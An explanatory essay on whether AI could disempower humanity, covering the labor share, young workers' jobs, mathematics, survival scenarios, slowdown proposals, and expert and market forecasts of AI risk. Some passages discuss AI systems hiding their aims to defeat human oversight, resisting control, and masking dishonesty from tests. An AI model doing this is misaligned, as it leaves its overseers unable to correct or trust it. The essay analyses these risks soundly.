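Labor's share of income is the key measure in Restrepo's model. In the United States it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By a different measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). On that measure, 2026 could be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers get less than half. The two measures aren't comparable, so they don't show a three-point fall in one quarter.

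AI probably caused little of the decline in labor's share. The share was around 63 percent in the late twentieth century and began falling in the early 2000s, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), an analysis by New York Fed staff. Only 1.6 points of the decline have come since the pandemic, and that drop resembles those after earlier recessions. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom.

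Part of the decline in labor's share of income isn't a loss to workers. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared reports an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who relabel their pay as profit to save tax. ITIF, a technology think tank, points out that national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn by letting their homes, and that this imputed income has grown faster than wages.

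Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labor's share of national income had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. According to official American figures, that stopped being true about twenty years ago, and the share has since fallen by about ten points. But workers can still vote and strike, so labor's share is at best a rough guide to their influence.

If AI is replacing people, the effect might appear first among young workers, because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Studies disagree about whether this is happening. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada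 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that young people were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure.

The French result fits a freeze on hiring beginners, while the Canadian one suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, is also hurting young people. Tracking which tasks AI becomes able to do would provide better evidence. If AI is responsible, young people's jobs should disappear soon after AI can do the tasks involved, and they shouldn't come back when the economy improves.

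Small effects so far don't guarantee that change will be gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models when displacement is slow and when it is sudden. If companies do best with a mixture of people and machines, they gradually reduce the human share. If each company does best with only one or the other, all-human companies can survive until machines become slightly cheaper, and then a whole industry can switch. Employment in such an industry would look healthy until just before it collapsed.

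### Mathematics after AI overtook the experts

Mathematicians are among the first experts to see AI overtake them at a central part of their work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, had predicted in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions.

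Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible, and denies that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. His best example is the problem of solving equations of the fifth degree. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then transformed algebra by explaining why, in terms of the symmetries of the solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but they still use Galois's ideas every day. Klainerman is right that a machine could produce proofs like Abel's without ideas like Galois's. But the example doesn't show that machines can't have such ideas, and this year mathematicians have quickly had to revise their views about what machines can't do.

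*Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026) goes further and defines mathematics as a human practice. On that view, a machine can't replace mathematicians, whatever it proves. But universities and governments decide how many mathematicians to pay, and they may not accept the definition.

Established mathematicians can benefit in the meantime. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career", and has used it to prove new theorems and write software. People at the start of their careers are much gloomier. Three MIT researchers surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports the results:

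| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | about 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |

Almost all of them answered before the October release. The survey recorded people's expectations during a few turbulent months, and as Romero notes, people who report a lower chance of staying have not necessarily decided to leave. Still, the survey shows that people can lose confidence in a career well before it disappears.

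The committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules in response to AI, which it says has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference received about twice as many submissions as in earlier years. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, under their own names, and must include a video in which one of them explains the work. In effect, the committee treats human understanding as worth protecting separately from results. Human choices still mattered here, since a group of people saw a problem and changed the rules within months. But the rules can't make human authors necessary for the results, and a video proves only that someone understood the paper well enough to present it.

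### When a loss of influence is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A fall in wages or employment, however steep, isn't enough by that standard.

Before 2000, labor's share of income usually fell early in an economic recovery and rose again later. Since then, it has not properly rebounded after a fall. A sustained rise during the next long expansion would suggest that workers are adjusting. If labor's share kept falling while more and more income went to the owners of compute, Restrepo's model would fit better. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and other capital, which would help to distinguish these two possibilities. They also want to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

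Those figures would measure how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. The earlier test, in which a government occasionally switches off an important system, would show more if human staff then had to run the service for a month. If they could run it, even slowly and expensively, people would have kept the ability to do without the machines. If nobody knew how to run it, the government's legal right to switch the system off would be of little use.

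That ability depends on training, which people can abandon too early. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach them. Mathematics could lose much of a generation of students this way. If most of today's students left and AI then stalled at proofs like Abel's, universities could hire again, but training a mathematician takes about ten years, and fewer people would be left to teach.

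## The case that humans would survive and keep control

People would survive the arrival of very powerful AI if any one of several safeguards worked. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four. By their definition, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, is reduced to a remnant population for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. But they count it as survival if AI governs the world and leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so people could survive in this sense and have no say in how the world is governed.

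### Four survival stories

In the first story, technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. But AI keeps improving and attracts enormous amounts of talent and money. Even a plateau at the human level might not protect humanity, because millions of human-level systems could be running much of the economy and many of the weapons. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so a barrier that held for fifty years would only delay the danger.

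In the cultural plateau scenario, humanity bans the research, perhaps by restricting the specialized chips it needs. But people disagree about the danger, governments and companies want the benefits, and anyone who stops alone leaves their rivals to carry on. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might overcome these obstacles if it was large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that developers could fix. The July break-in at Hugging Face was clearly the work of AI agents, but it did little damage, and OpenAI could blame it on having turned off safeguards. Even large harms don't always lead to bans, as with cars, which remain legal although they kill more than a million people a year.

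A safeguard that prevents a small disaster might therefore also prevent the ban that would have stopped a larger one. Cappelen and colleagues want safety researchers to prepare to use the accidents that happen despite safeguards, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

In the alignment story, AI becomes very powerful but has no reason to destroy people. It wouldn't have to care about them. An AI that only wanted to explore space, for example, could leave. But a company has no use for an AI that leaves, so it would build another that stayed, probably to help the company beat its competitors. That AI would need resources that people also need, and it might resist their attempts to control it. Replying to a critic who defended alignment, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

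In the oversight scenario, some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Every method of doing this depends on something that can fail, such as a human reviewer or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over time. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one in 1,000 years is 63 percent.

However, the total risk can stay small if the annual risk shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving forever. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to fluctuate instead, because AI will sometimes gain a new ability before anyone knows how to make it safe. Their pessimism about oversight depends on these dangerous periods recurring for as long as AI exists, which is hard to predict even a decade ahead.

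### How the chances combine

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure. Each is the chance that a safeguard fails if the earlier ones already have. If every safeguard has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it is one in 10,000. (The paper says the optimist therefore rates survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is really the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.)

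Few people would give all four safeguards the same chance of working. The table shows numbers that might suit someone who expects training to give AI decent aims, and numbers that might suit someone who mostly accepts the argument for extinction.

| What saves humanity | Optimist: chance if the earlier ones fail | Optimist: overall chance | Pessimist: chance if the earlier ones fail | Pessimist: overall chance |
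|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 30% | 30.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Ban | 20% | 14.0% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Alignment | 80% | 44.8% | 20% | 17.1% |
| Oversight | 60% | 6.7% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Nothing | – | 4.5% | – | 61.6% |

The optimist's 60 percent chance that oversight succeeds is generous. If alignment has failed because AI systems learned to hide their aims, human oversight will probably fail too. If oversight has a 10 percent chance of success instead, the optimist's risk of destruction rises from 4.5 to about 10 percent.

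People are less likely to keep control than to survive. Nearly half of the optimist's 95.5 percent chance of survival comes from alignment, and an AI that means people no harm might still run the world. If that happened in half of those cases, the chance that people survive and keep control would be only about 73 percent.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent, since anyone who puts it lower has to be very confident in some survival story. But they assume that only one thing has to go right for humanity to survive, while Soares supposed that four did. Whether one is enough depends on the safety measure. A worldwide ban would be enough by itself, but a shutdown switch is useless unless somebody also notices when to press it.

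### Merging with machines

Kurzweil and Chalmers both hope that people will keep up with AI by merging with it. Chalmers is more cautious because he isn't certain that an upload would be the same person, so he would rather upload gradually. Surgeons might replace 1 percent of a brain each month with electronic parts that did the same job, and after 100 months the whole mind would run on hardware. There would be no obvious moment when one person died and another took over.

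Gradual replacement of the brain avoids making a second copy of someone, but it doesn't settle whether the person survives. Gradual change can still destroy something, as when a heap of sand loses one grain at a time until there is no heap. And if somebody kept the removed tissue and reassembled it, the restored brain would have a good claim to be the original.

Cappelen and colleagues cite a doubt raised by the judge Richard Posner, who observed that people usually regard early hominids as extinct, not as an earlier stage of humanity. If he is right, a merged humanity would be our successor rather than a continuation of us. That would still be a much milder end than a massacre, since nobody would have to die early.

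The practical problems may matter more. A 100-month brain replacement would take more than five times as long as the intelligence explosion in the earlier example with an r of 1.386, which took 19 months. Merging could therefore protect people only if the explosion was slow or somebody held AI back until they were ready. Merging also wouldn't guarantee that they kept control. If most of a person's thinking ran in a data center, the data center's owner could slow that thinking down, change it or charge more for it.

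### A singularity that people absorb

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), wrote that the takeoff had started and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich quickly enough to consider new policies. He also expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology and are calm because they expect slow change, Altman expects rapid change and trusts people to adapt.

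His predictions for specific years have done well so far. He said 2026 would likely bring systems that can work out new insights, and this year AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. His next prediction, that robots able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027, is not yet due.

The claim that people will adapt is harder to check because it has no date or measure. The organizers of STOC adapted within months by rewriting their rules, but some young mathematicians no longer expect to have a career. Altman became less confident after the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden".

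The essay describes progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks steep ahead and flat behind. That is true of an exponential, and people might well get used to one, but they would find it much harder if each doubling came sooner than the last. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is evidence against a single smooth curve, though it doesn't prove that the acceleration will continue.

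Altman also made the good outcome conditional on developers first solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman's essay tried to reassure people when things would not turn out fine by default. That criticism seems fair, since the essay doesn't explain how to solve alignment, which is the hardest step. Developers haven't solved it yet either. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

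VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were warning that people might not be able to control even perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond human understanding. On that view, the first step in *The Gentle Singularity* wouldn't be enough even if developers managed it.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Many people who think alignment will succeed expect AI to do much of the research. Each generation of systems would help people test and correct the next, so safety would improve along with capability. Anthropic's agents have already outperformed human researchers on one safety problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

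The main reply is that capability research may be easier to automate than safety research. An agent trying to speed up training can measure its progress by timing the program, but one trying to make a model honest has no such score, because an honest model and one that has learned to hide its lies can give the same answers. In the supervision experiment, people supplied the score.

AI could speed up safety research and still leave people in more danger. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away and the methods needed to control it are four years away. If AI makes capability research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the system arrives in one year and the methods in two.

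Those multipliers aren't fixed, since a company can decide to give most of its AI researchers safety problems. More labor would help with tasks such as searching for flaws, but it couldn't supply a reliable test of honesty, because nobody knows how to write one. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AI-assisted safety research is a reasonable hope, but it needs time, which is one reason its supporters also want to slow AI development.

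### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

Such tools matter because the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing while the others slow, and loses by slowing alone. To change the outcome, the tools would have to let companies and governments check that their rivals had slowed, and be ready before AI research could proceed without people.

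Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, along with limits on the speed of self-improvement. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

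His most specific proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and imagines that a runaway loop might need just six more generations of models. Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei wanted.

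Even the longer wait would gain less time than this suggests, because the previous model could keep doing research. A company might also avoid the rule by continually training one model and never declaring it new. To make a difference, a waiting period would have to cover every leading company, define "new model" to close this loophole, and let safety researchers use the model while capability researchers wait. It would then set a minimum generation time, which is enough under Ord's theorem to rule out a finite-time singularity, though not very fast growth.

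Competition limits voluntary delays. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company that made many such delays would fall behind unless its rivals made them too.

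Evaluators inside companies would help only if they could report their findings to someone with the power to act. METR's findings about Anthropic, for example, reached the public with much of the key evidence redacted. Amodei also suggests letting the government block training or releases. That power would prevent a disaster only if officials could recognize a dangerous model before it escaped control, and the AI Security Institute's warning suggests that they can't yet do so reliably.

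Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. For this to work, someone would have to invent a way to measure how far a system exceeds those abilities.

Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small developers can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but doesn't think the company winning the race should set the pace.

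Sacks's objection is strongest against audits and risk assessments, which cost small companies proportionally more. A law could exempt small developers, but safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify. The objection is weaker against a waiting period, which would hold back the leaders most, because a start-up without a frontier model has nothing to delay. Karpf's point is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake. In any case, VandeHei and Allen note that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

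On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal in 2027 at the G20, a group of major economies. Almost any government could agree to that principle without changing anything it does. The agreement would affect whether humans keep control only if the countries with the most powerful AI, above all the United States and China, turned it into duties that inspectors could check. For example, they could be required to show regularly that people can shut down an important system and manage without it.

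## How likely experts, forecasters and markets think it is

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, ranging from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the people listed are estimating only extinction, while others also count a permanent loss of human power. Few have published a calculation like Carlsmith's, so it is hard to tell what would change their minds. Surveys and forecasting tournaments at least put the same question to many people. They can also separate the chance of an intelligence explosion from the chance of a catastrophe, which a single figure for "doom" combines.

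### What AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Each person saw only some of the questions.

Researchers answered the questions about an explosion on the assumption that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 300 of them read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. They then said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Others estimated how soon progress would become explosive, or how soon AI would be vastly better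 than people.

| After high-level machine intelligence | Median in 2016 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument for an explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

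The typical researcher therefore took an explosion seriously but did not expect it to be quick. The argument is about all technology, so it describes something closer to the technological singularity than to a speed-up of AI research alone. The medians hardly moved in seven years, although AI changed a great deal.

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in several ways, and gave different wordings to different people at random.

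| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

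The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. None of the figures is a probability of extinction alone, since the first three include disempowerment and the last covers any outcome as bad as extinction.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than a disaster from AI in general. But the people asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities on average, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The mean was lowest when researchers had to divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, even though that question assumed that the powerful machines would exist.

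Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance at every occupation was 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks.

Some of the forecasts have already failed. The researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years after the forecast. This error shows that expertise in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it, though the researchers could still be right about extinction.

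### Newer surveys

A newer survey has come out since early 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated the AI Impacts survey as the most recent large one. More than half of the AI researchers who answered the newer survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said that faster progress would. Opinion has probably moved toward slowing down, though the 2023 survey didn't offer stopping as an answer.

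*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. They disagreed about how soon recursive improvement could happen, how dangerous it would be, and whether it was possible at all.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths (about one person in 8,300) or a loss of $100 billion, so someone could think one quite likely and still think extinction almost impossible.

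### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people who have predicted political and economic events unusually well in earlier tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they made, debated and revised forecasts, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasons.

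*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives forecasts for all causes of catastrophe combined, including nuclear war and disease. The median specialist saw a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 percent and 1 percent. Estimates of extinction caused by AI were much further apart. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

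Months of discussion didn't close the gap, and a later study suggests why. It brought together specialists worried about AI, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and skeptics, mainly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked together for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

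The skeptics are hard to move because they start from such a low probability. To go from 0.12 percent to 20 percent, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong. A frightening accident, for example, could also happen in a world where people learn from it and fix the problem.

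The tournament also had 38 shorter-term questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on them overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all, and that language models beat their forecasts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

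This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over specialists on AI. Their extinction estimates could still be right, because a person could be wrong about how fast AI would improve but right that people would keep it under control. Forecasters have also done better over shorter periods. When Epoch AI and two partners checked forecasts for 2025, the median forecast was mostly right on tests of AI research ability.

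### Forecasts of an acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller group how likely it was that AI progress would soon accelerate enough to fit the six years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the median answers as 20 percent for specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent for superforecasters. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18 percent in a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on projects that take a month.

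There were only eight specialists and ten superforecasters, so one or two people could have shifted these medians. A tripling of the pace is much less than most people mean by an explosion, and METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled. Still, the specialists' figure for acceleration was only two and a half times the superforecasters', whereas the worried group's figure for catastrophe was more than 150 times the skeptics'. The two comparisons involve different people, but the contrast suggests the larger disagreement is about what would follow an acceleration.

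The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round on whether AI-driven research would lead to an explosion of capabilities. The round published in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time and added one on METR's time horizon. Repeating a question shows how the same people change their minds, and time-horizon forecasts can be scored within a year or two.

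In the panel's best-known result, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and that 28 percent would choose a slow one. The institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticizes that reading. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23 percent while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute has since corrected its wording.

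### What interest rates can reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their behavior might be more informative than their opinions. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them, or if they expect to be dead and unable to use their savings. If enough people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

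Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and that people don't otherwise care whether they spend now or later. If they expect to spend 2 percent more next year, they will lend $100 only if they get at least $102 back. If they expect to spend 30 percent more, they will want $130. If they expect to spend 2 percent more but also see a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by then, they will want about $113, because they have only a 90 percent chance of collecting it.

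The same reasoning gives the yearly yield on a bond that pays out in 30 years. With 2 percent growth, people will spend 1.81 times as much by then, so a promised dollar is worth 1/1.81, or 55 cents, today. A 20 percent chance of extinction cuts that to 44 cents, which raises the yield from 2 to 2.8 percent.

| Chance of the event within 30 years | Yield if the event is extinction | Yield if it makes people 100 times as rich |
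|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 9.6% |

The two columns are almost the same because a dollar is worth very little to someone who is 100 times as rich. High rates therefore couldn't show which outcome investors expected. The test also can't detect small risks. If investors agreed with the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent, yields would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, and ordinary economic news could easily hide that. But if they thought extinction within 30 years was 90 percent likely, yields would be around 10 percent.

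Chow and his co-authors found that real interest rates for 30 to 50 years ahead were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI might make today's goods cheaper, but it might also create new goods that people badly want. Someone who expected a treatment that added thirty healthy years to their life might save more to afford it, so expecting rapid growth could lower interest rates.

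Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected general AI sooner.

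Andrews and Farboodi compared these movements with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce movements this large about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. A second method gave 8 percent. For the 30 trading days on either side, neither method gave a statistically significant result. Investors probably react to new models, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

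It is even less clear what the reaction means. In the simplest model, each release lowered either investors' expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points. If it was the chance of an extreme outcome that fell, and the effects lasted, 30 releases would have cut that estimate by almost 3 points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate above 3 percent a year, or about 60 percent over 30 years. That doesn't fit the low interest rates that Chow and his co-authors found, so either the effects faded or something else was pushing yields down.

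Andrews and Farboodi discuss several alternatives. The gains from AI might go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income, and their demand for safe assets would lower yields even if growth sped up. AI might also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

Daniel Björkegren built on an earlier version of their study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). He found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. A study that averaged the two could find little reaction even if investors reacted to both. For now, the interest-rate test is useful mainly as evidence against the claim that investors confidently expect a singularity or extinction within a few decades.

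### Why these probabilities deserve limited trust

A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of such days. Nobody can check estimates of extinction by AI this way, because there is no set of past civilizations that built superintelligence. People have nothing to anchor their estimates, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers also gave different answers to different wordings, though they are more used to numbers and might be harder to sway.

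Estimates also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean. At a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, 59 people gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People who already think the danger is serious are more likely to attend such events, so these figures aren't a reliable measure of expert opinion in general.

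Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its survey. The invitations described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting mainly worried people, and AI Impacts found no sign of a large bias. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought they were slanted toward existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many skeptics declined for the same reason, the published figures are too high.

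Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence", which names a central step in the argument for extinction. Some skeptics may be less worried because they don't know the argument, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn it.

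Commercial interests could push estimates either way, because making a technology sound dangerously powerful may attract both investors and regulators. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that the risk from current models was low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. A former employee seems unlikely to give such a warning to promote the company's technology, though people who take jobs in AI safety tend to be worried before they start.

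Experts have a poor record of predicting AI progress, both individually and as a group. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a report on an expert survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom warned that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when the question is asked. More recently, experts and superforecasters have made the opposite error and underestimated progress. Nobody knows which error applies to forecasts about the rest of the century, so we can't simply correct for either.

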